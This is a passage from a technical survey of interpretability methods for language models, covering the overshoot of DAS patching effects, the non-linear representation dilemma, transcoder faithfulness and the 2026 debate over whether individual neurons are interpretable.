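Tanyel and Ayvaz generalise the cancellation in the table. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. Patching along a unit vector d adds (d·Δ)d to the state, so to first order it changes the output by

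(w·d)(d·Δ)

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore change the output more than patching the whole state only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. In the small network the output is linear, so the sums are exact. Within h₁ and h₂, the part along v contributes +2 and the rest contributes −2, for a total of 0.

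They also prove how large a part's effect can get. For one pair of inputs, the best single direction lies halfway between w and Δ, and its effect is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

In the small network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2), so this is ½(2 + √40), or about 4.16. Patching along that direction moves the output from 1 to 5.16, even though the source's output is only 3. The remaining directions contribute −2.16. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will tend towards this direction, although h₃ carries the input.

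Patching the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state, where θ is the angle between w and Δ. This factor is 1 when w and Δ point the same way and grows as they approach a right angle. For the small network, the angle is about 72 degrees and the factor is 2.08.

### What the training objective contributes

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started at the readout, the last residual-stream vector at the last token. The input affects the prediction only through this vector, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this effect the total effect and measure it by how far the log odds move from the base input's answer toward the source input's.

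DAS normally trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the target answer's probability rises, even after the patched model matches the source run. The median effect of the learned direction was 1.64–3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. In the tasks with two answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula allows an effect of up to 3.3 times the total effect. For most models, the angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1–5.6%.

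The researchers then changed only the objective, training DAS from the same initial directions to minimise the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect. The patch's effect was then typically within 3% of the total effect. An objective that matches the source run's whole next-token distribution gave effects of 0.91–1.06 times the total effect.

On held-out prompts about cities and other entities, patching along the direction DAS found still exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. Such testing reveals when a direction works only on the training examples, but not when it pushes every example too far.

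Even a faithful subspace can produce an excess if the base and source differ in two features that affect the output in opposite ways, because patching one feature alone should then have a larger effect than patching both. Some of the agreement tasks changed the subject's noun as well as its number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that changed only the number, the typical excess hardly changed, which is good evidence that opposing features don't explain the excess in agreement tasks. In other tasks, part of the excess could come from real opposing signals, such as the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in truth judgements.

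### Inside the network

At earlier layers, the effect of patching a whole state isn't known in advance, so the researchers measured it. In six models with up to about a billion parameters, they compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of those changes were small, and the median was 0.04 times the total effect.

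Much of the excess came through attention. Patching a word's activation along a learned direction may make the last token attend much more to that word, even though patching the whole activation wouldn't. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by freezing all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. Freezing the weights removed 58% of the excess, while patching the whole activation kept 90% of its effect.

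The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source reviews have the opposite sentiment, and the table gives all effects as multiples of the total effect.

| Where | DAS | Whole state | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
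| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Under whole-state patching, "sweet" at layer 8 matters more than "cherished" at layer 10. The DAS column alone would suggest the opposite.

The training objective also mattered inside the network. When the researchers trained DAS to match the total effect of the input, its effect still exceeded that of whole-state patching at most positions, because a single position usually produces only a fraction of that total. When they trained it to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same position, its effect stayed close to that target. Mean differences, which are not trained on the output, also stayed close to the effect of whole-state patching on most tasks.

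These experiments show that the objective largely determines the size of a learned effect, but a direction can have an effect of the right size and still be wrong. In the small network, the dormant pathway changes the output by +2, exactly as much as the whole state does.

### A check for reported effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of whole-state patching wherever someone reports a learned effect. Researchers should patch the position both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, because a state may matter only in combination, and use the larger contribution as the reference. If the learned effect exceeds this reference, they should attribute the excess to the training objective rather than treat it as stronger evidence about the position. If whole-state patching has no clear effect, a learned effect isn't evidence that the model uses the position. Researchers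 should also freeze attention to see how the effect reaches the output.

This check changes how some published results should be interpreted. On the benchmark CausalGym, which ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's code swaps the positions of base and source, which matters in 19 of its 29 tasks. With the swap corrected, mean differences and probes scored close to whole-state patching, while DAS still scored higher. A method can therefore rank higher partly because it optimizes for large effects.

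In another case, patching a sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% at a location where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Repeating the experiment gave 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85–137%, so patching the direction may not score higher than patching the whole state.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures whether the answer changes, not by how much, so it can fail to show that DAS exceeds the total effect. In 317 of the 1,103 readout cases where DAS did exceed it, both DAS and whole-state patching were correct on every test pair.

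Whole-state patching measures the net effect of everything at a position, so it would show no effect if two real signals cancelled. It is the right reference for what the position contributes to the output, but finding no effect doesn't rule out that the position contains the variable.

### Any network, any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activation before it swaps coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and some features may not lie along straight lines. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm for the task it solves.

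The proof assumes that all possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer. It also assumes that every output is reachable from every layer and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The addition example shows how the proof works. Since no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input. An unrestricted map can therefore convert activations into new coordinates, each of which identifies the entire input. We assign one of these coordinates to S and leave another unused.

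Suppose we now patch the coordinate for S from the source (4, 0, 7) into the base (1, 2, 3). One coordinate then identifies the source and the others identify the base, a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can therefore translate this combination back into any activation we like. We choose one from which the remaining layers output 7, as the diagram with S requires. There are always enough suitable activations, because uncountably many produce each output, while the inputs yield only countably many combinations.

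For the diagram with T, we do the same but choose an activation that leads to 8. The network then matches both diagrams perfectly. The map alone combines the two inputs, acting as a lookup table, so the match provides no evidence about how the network adds.

The researchers also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice by training maps made from reversible neural networks on the task with two pairs of objects. With a rotation, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which might suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80%.

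Flexible maps matched language models from the Pythia family almost perfectly to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task. This held for models with random weights at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Rotations approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

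A map that exists in theory may still be hard to learn. One diagram for the task with object pairs stores the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity but that the map wasn't flexible enough to use it.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but allowing any map makes the test meaningless, and there is no principled way to choose a limit between the two.

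### Restricting the map or demanding generalisation

One response is to still allow only rotations and other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear. As their 410-million-parameter model got better at the task during training, the accuracy of linear maps rose at roughly the same rate, whereas the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. They find this suggestive but can't turn it into a formal argument.

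Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly. Circles such as the one for the days of the week need more than one dimension, but a linear map can still isolate the plane they lie in. The lack of known exceptions supports using linear maps by default, though researchers who look mostly with linear methods are unlikely to find any.

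The restriction prevents the lookup table, but the dormant pathway and the excess at the readout can still occur because both involve single directions, the simplest kind of linear map.

Another response is to require that the match hold for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy was low. A lookup table fails the same way because it has no entries for the new names.

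Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old philosophical debate, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under loose enough rules, almost any physical system could count as running a given program. Geiger and colleagues accept unrestricted maps as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, because such a map gives full control over the network's behaviour. But they don't think every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system does in cases nobody has tested.

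Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike when one pair shows shapes and the other shows faces. If she does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, that explanation was too general. Similarly, if a model uses one variable for "the price is above the minimum", that variable should still work when the price is in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how models behave on such variations.

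Researchers need to test with both new inputs and whole-state patching because the two methods reveal different errors. Testing on new names revealed the error in Sutter's map, but testing on new prompts didn't reveal the excess in the DAS experiments.

### Finding the inputs on which a diagram holds

Most real scores fall between chance and 100%. An accuracy of 78% might mean that the diagram is slightly wrong everywhere or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues developed a method to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026).

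They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on a logic task with three true-or-false conditions, where the answer is

(A and B) or C

The model was right 99.7% of the time, and the researchers kept only the inputs it got right. They then used DAS to look for places that carry the final answer. One was near the end of the input, as expected, but another, earlier in the input, had an accuracy of about 78%.

To find out why, they swapped the learned part of the activation between pairs of inputs, in both directions. They linked two inputs if both swaps gave the result the diagram predicted, then searched for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. In the main group, "A and B" was nearly always false. The answer then equals C, so a location that carries only C appears to carry the answer.

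A short calculation supports this interpretation. Suppose the place carries exactly C, and each condition is true half the time. If C is true in the source, the patched model outputs "true", as the diagram predicts. If C is false in the source, the patched output is right only when "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens with probability ¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¾ = 0.625. The expected accuracy is ½ + ½ × 0.625, about 81%, which is close to the 78% that DAS reached.

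Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the diagram as a separate variable. Using DAS, they found an almost perfect match for it at a later position and a partial match at an earlier one. They analysed the partial match the same way and found A, which let them recover the full structure of the calculation.

A diagram is guaranteed to score well on inputs chosen because it works on them, so a good score within a group is weak evidence by itself. In the remaining inputs, "A and B" is true and the answer is always "true", so a swap of C couldn't have failed. To check that the groups reflect a real difference, the researchers trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to. Classifiers using the truth of the three conditions and classifiers using SAE latents both succeeded and mostly agreed. The missing variable was easy to recognise because the formula was known, but this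 will be harder in tasks where nobody knows the right diagram.

### How certain an intervention score is

A patch that scores perfectly on a sample may still fail on other inputs. If it succeeds on all n independent, randomly chosen pairs, we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is at least 0.05^(1/n), which is 97.0% for 100 pairs and 99.0% for 300. If it succeeds on 78 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 69–85%.

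These figures are valid only if researchers learn the subspace on separate data and account for the number of places they searched. If they tried 50 places and report one that succeeded on all 300 pairs, a simple correction divides the 5% chance of error by 50, which reduces the lower bound on accuracy from 99.0% to 97.7%.

Pairs that share inputs aren't independent. One hundred inputs can form 9,900 ordered pairs, but these contain much less information than 9,900 independent pairs would. Tanyel and Ayvaz reduce this problem by keeping each pair together with its reverse when they resample the data to estimate uncertainty.

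A guarantee of this kind covers only the inputs that researchers sampled from, and it applies to the patch's score without establishing the mechanism behind it. In the small network, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 succeeds for every possible pair of inputs, so more data would raise the guaranteed accuracy towards 100% without showing that the patch works through a value that is always 0 when the network runs unpatched.

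## Replacing parts of the model and reading its own neurons

Patching can test a diagram of a computation only after someone has proposed one, and nobody has proposed diagrams for most of what a language model does. Researchers therefore also try to generate diagrams automatically, by replacing the parts of the model that are hardest to read with simpler ones and tracing how the simpler parts affect one another.

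### From rebuilding a vector to imitating a step

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation and returns the same activation, rebuilt from a few latents. A transcoder has the same design, but it takes the vector x that an MLP block reads and predicts the vector that the block writes:

ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

A transcoder is trained to minimise ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is its output, plus a penalty on active latents. It therefore learns to approximate the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations it receives.

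| | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | The same activation, rebuilt |
| Transcoder | The vector one MLP reads | The vector that MLP writes |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The vector one MLP reads | Parts of what that MLP and later ones write |
| Replacement model | A text | Probabilities for the next token |
| Attribution graph | One text and one output | Active latents, with a strength for each link between them |

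In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that the model strengthens over several layers can appear once instead of once per layer. A replacement model here keeps the original model's attention blocks but uses transcoders in place of its MLPs.

The links in an attribution graph are easy to calculate because the path from one transcoder latent to a later one contains no MLP, only attention and the residual stream, which adds vectors. If researchers hold the attention weights and the rescaling step at their values for this text, the whole path is linear. At the same position, a latent with strength a that writes along d contributes a(d·e) to the input of a later latent that reads along e. For example, if a "spider" latent has strength 2 and d·e is 0.6, it contributes 1.2, which is 80% of the later latent's input if that input totals 1.5. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't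 show why the model attended where it did.

Transcoders make errors, so the graph, like the SAE circuits described earlier, also has error nodes. These nodes guarantee that the replacement matches the original output on that text, so the match is not evidence for the graph. The replacement score is more informative because it measures the share of the influence on the output that passes through latents rather than error nodes.

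### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it differently than the MLP does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this a lack of mechanistic faithfulness. Olah argues that an SAE with an awkward dictionary may be hard to use but doesn't mislead anyone about what an activation contains. A transcoder with the wrong mechanism can mislead, because it may fail on inputs unlike its training data.

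Olah's example is a network that returns the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on a single input, through two neurons. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the two neurons for each input almost exactly.

Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), turn up in 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned an extra latent, which adds

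p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. This latent detects p and writes p. The latents for the first three inputs shifted so that they stayed off when p appeared. The network itself has no unit for p and handles it like any other input.

To see why training favours the extra latent, take λ = 1 and b = 2. At p the dot product p·x is 3, so the latent fires at strength 1 and produces exactly the right output. Memorising p therefore takes one active latent, while the network's own method takes three. If p makes up a share f of the data and each active latent adds a penalty of c, memorising lowers the average penalty by 2fc. Olah varied how often p appeared and how strongly training rewarded sparsity, and found that memorisation depended on the product of the two, as this calculation would suggest.

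Lowering the first input from 1 to 0.9 shows the difference in mechanism. The network then returns (0.9, 1, 1). In the transcoder, p·x falls to 2.9 and the latent's strength to 0.9, so all three outputs fall to 0.9, assuming the other latents stay off.

The Jacobian records this kind of dependence. For the first three coordinates at p, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's consists entirely of ones. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two to the training loss:

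‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6, even though the transcoder's output at p is perfect. Calculating both matrices in full would take too much computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. In the experiment, this removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the first three inputs stayed slightly rotated.

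Olah presents the note as very preliminary and doesn't claim that Jacobian matching is ideal. A transcoder can exploit this objective by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which have steep slopes but are barely active. An exact match may also be the wrong goal for a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large response that belongs to the feature and nine small ones that are by-products of superposition.

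A transcoder also has to predict the model's real state after every step, which limits how unfaithful it can be. This limit is presumably looser for cross-layer transcoders, in which one latent can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

Olah distinguishes unfaithful descriptions from those that are only needlessly complicated. The ten latents that cover Claude's curve of character counts make the calculation tedious to follow, but someone who works through them can still reach the right conclusion. The memorising latent is unfaithful because anyone who found it in a graph would wrongly conclude that the network recognises p.

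### Checking replacements on real models

Researchers can compare a replacement's output with the original's and intervene to test whether the links in the graph are real. Kim, Kim and colleagues did both for three vision transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025). Their residual replacement model replaces the residual stream at every layer with SAE latents and links latents in neighbouring layers, so it doesn't model attention or MLPs separately. They averaged each latent over all parts of the image and selected the latents with the largest estimated effect on the predicted class.

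The table gives the range across the three models on 1,500 images. Each figure is an average over circuits of different sizes.

| Test | Selected latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Class score reproduced by these latents alone | 82–94% | 27–30% |
| Class score lost without them | 99.6–99.8% | 78–90% |
| Fall in later latents' activity when earlier ones are ablated | 54–55% | 31–36% |

The first row shows a good result, but only for the final output. The second adds little, since removing random latents also eliminated most of the score. Only the last row tests the links. Ablating the selected latents in one layer roughly halved the activity of the selected latents in later layers, compared with a fall of about a third for random ones. So the links are partly real, but the gap is much smaller than one would expect from the first row.

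*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested whether transcoders do better than a much simpler replacement for the MLPs in language models. The simpler method keeps roughly the 50 strongest neurons in each MLP on each token and sets the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this alone did badly, and its reconstruction was worse than always guessing the mean. After one linear map was trained to correct the pruned output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, by KL divergence, although the reconstruction was still much worse. The same pattern appeared in other models.

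Adding further terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's behaviour. This seems right and fits the weak relation between reconstruction and damage in SAEs. It is less clear that neurons are the better replacement, because the linear map was trained partly on the KL divergence used in the comparison. On 30 prompts, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons when 10–100 units were active, but TopK transcoders did not.

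Many transcoder latents were copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Because they fire often, they accounted for 58–83% of all latent activity in those layers. They were rare in early layers.

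The neuron features also did best on the Jacobian comparison that Olah proposed. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian matched the MLP's mainly through its neuron features, and the pruned neurons alone matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. The other latents may be computing the right output differently from the MLP, which is the failure in Olah's example. But Olah expects superposition to blur the true Jacobian, so a poor match for a latent that combines many neurons doesn't prove that the latent is unfaithful.

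Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders from different random starts. Of about 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features, meaning latents that match a neuron. So 94% of the neuron features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the other latents. The paper's claim that only neuron features recur is too strong for its largest dictionary, where 22,000 of a million latents reappeared and fewer than half of those were neuron features. Even there, only about 1% of the latents that don't match a neuron reappeared.

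Transcoders had one clear advantage. When the researchers searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the transcoder latent they selected had the phrase in its strongest example 76% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never did. Transcoders can evidently describe distinctions that have no dedicated neuron in the model, but this doesn't show that the MLP uses those distinctions.

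### What one neuron reads and writes

If the most faithful latents are copies of neurons, it may be simpler to study the neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a context-dependent steering vector, since it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

In most current models, each neuron also reads along two fixed directions, called gate and up. If their dot products with the MLP's input are g and u, the activation is

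a = SiLU(g) · u

where SiLU is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. For g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. For g = 3 and u = −2 it is about −5.7, and the neuron writes the opposite vector. For g = −3 and u = 2 it is only about −0.3. The two signs can have different roles, so researchers often treat each neuron as two units, or poles.

The fixed directions don't guarantee that a neuron has one meaning. Many neurons respond to texts that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity and have usually explained by superposition. If that explanation is right, the units worth studying are combinations of neurons, and finding them would require an SAE or a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this view in January 2026 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse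 a basis as SAE latents, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

### Goodfire's case that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its first examples of superposition, including one that Cammarata helped find. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network had stored information about the car there to recover later. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons.

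According to the essay, InceptionV1's last layers were illegible because of its architecture and weak tools. Improving the architecture while keeping the same size and training data made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, rather than mixing unrelated things.

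Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity in language models as recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

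Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as a single job. The second choice matters a great deal, because a determined reader who accepts a chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" as a single job could connect many other pairs of topics. To interpret the 90%, one would want to know how random mixtures of neurons score under the same rules.

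The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests more specific claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, it rose by 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

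Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that was far more important than the others. Grouping by connections is better than judging whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike to a person, because it is based on what the neuron does in the model.

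AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a language model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. As with SAE labels, a far too broad description could pass this test. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted token by token from the description. The predicted values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents also used descriptions to write texts on which neurons fired more strongly than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

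Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by examining what neurons output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in texts about the Gospel of John and also in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Judged by its output, the neuron has one role, although the inputs that activate it look like a random mixture. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

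In the companion piece on safety uses, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search.

### Objections to reading neurons directly

The first public objections concerned how much the October essay had established. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far,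 and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Hilton's figure is about how much anyone has explained so far, and Cammarata's 90% is about whether single units have short descriptions, so the two don't contradict each other. A model with a million clearly labeled neurons could still be very hard to understand.

A research group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) gave a more detailed reply to the November results in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also grew with model size in the three other families that don't use mixture-of-experts.

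These results weaken the impression that 92% of a model's neurons can be ignored. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token, and with that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12%. However, the test doesn't show that any of these neurons are hard to interpret, and a graph for one output may need far fewer of them.

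The same post also questions why neurons in experts look so selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. Much of the selectivity may therefore come from sorting the tokens, whether or not the router does it. The group hasn't yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

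Another limit is that the evidence for interpretable neurons mostly concerns strong activations, so it may not apply to a behaviour that depends on many weak ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder latents, but that neurons did noticeably worse over the full range of activation strengths. Tigges and colleagues likewise find that the strongest activations matter most and are the easiest to describe.

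The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) supports part of Cammarata's argument about superposition. It describes superposition in large language models as an unproven hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove it, and methods such as SAEs can find interpretable features even without superposition. But a mistaken example in an image model doesn't show that language models lack superposition.

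Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model without spare capacity, but not among the MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that compression everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

This view is compatible with most of the evidence for legible neurons, and it would leave the stream hard to read. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 neurons that matter for a token all write into a stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, different combinations of neurons could add up to the same vector. A researcher who has only the residual stream, without a recording of the neurons as they fired, would still have to infer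 which ones contributed.
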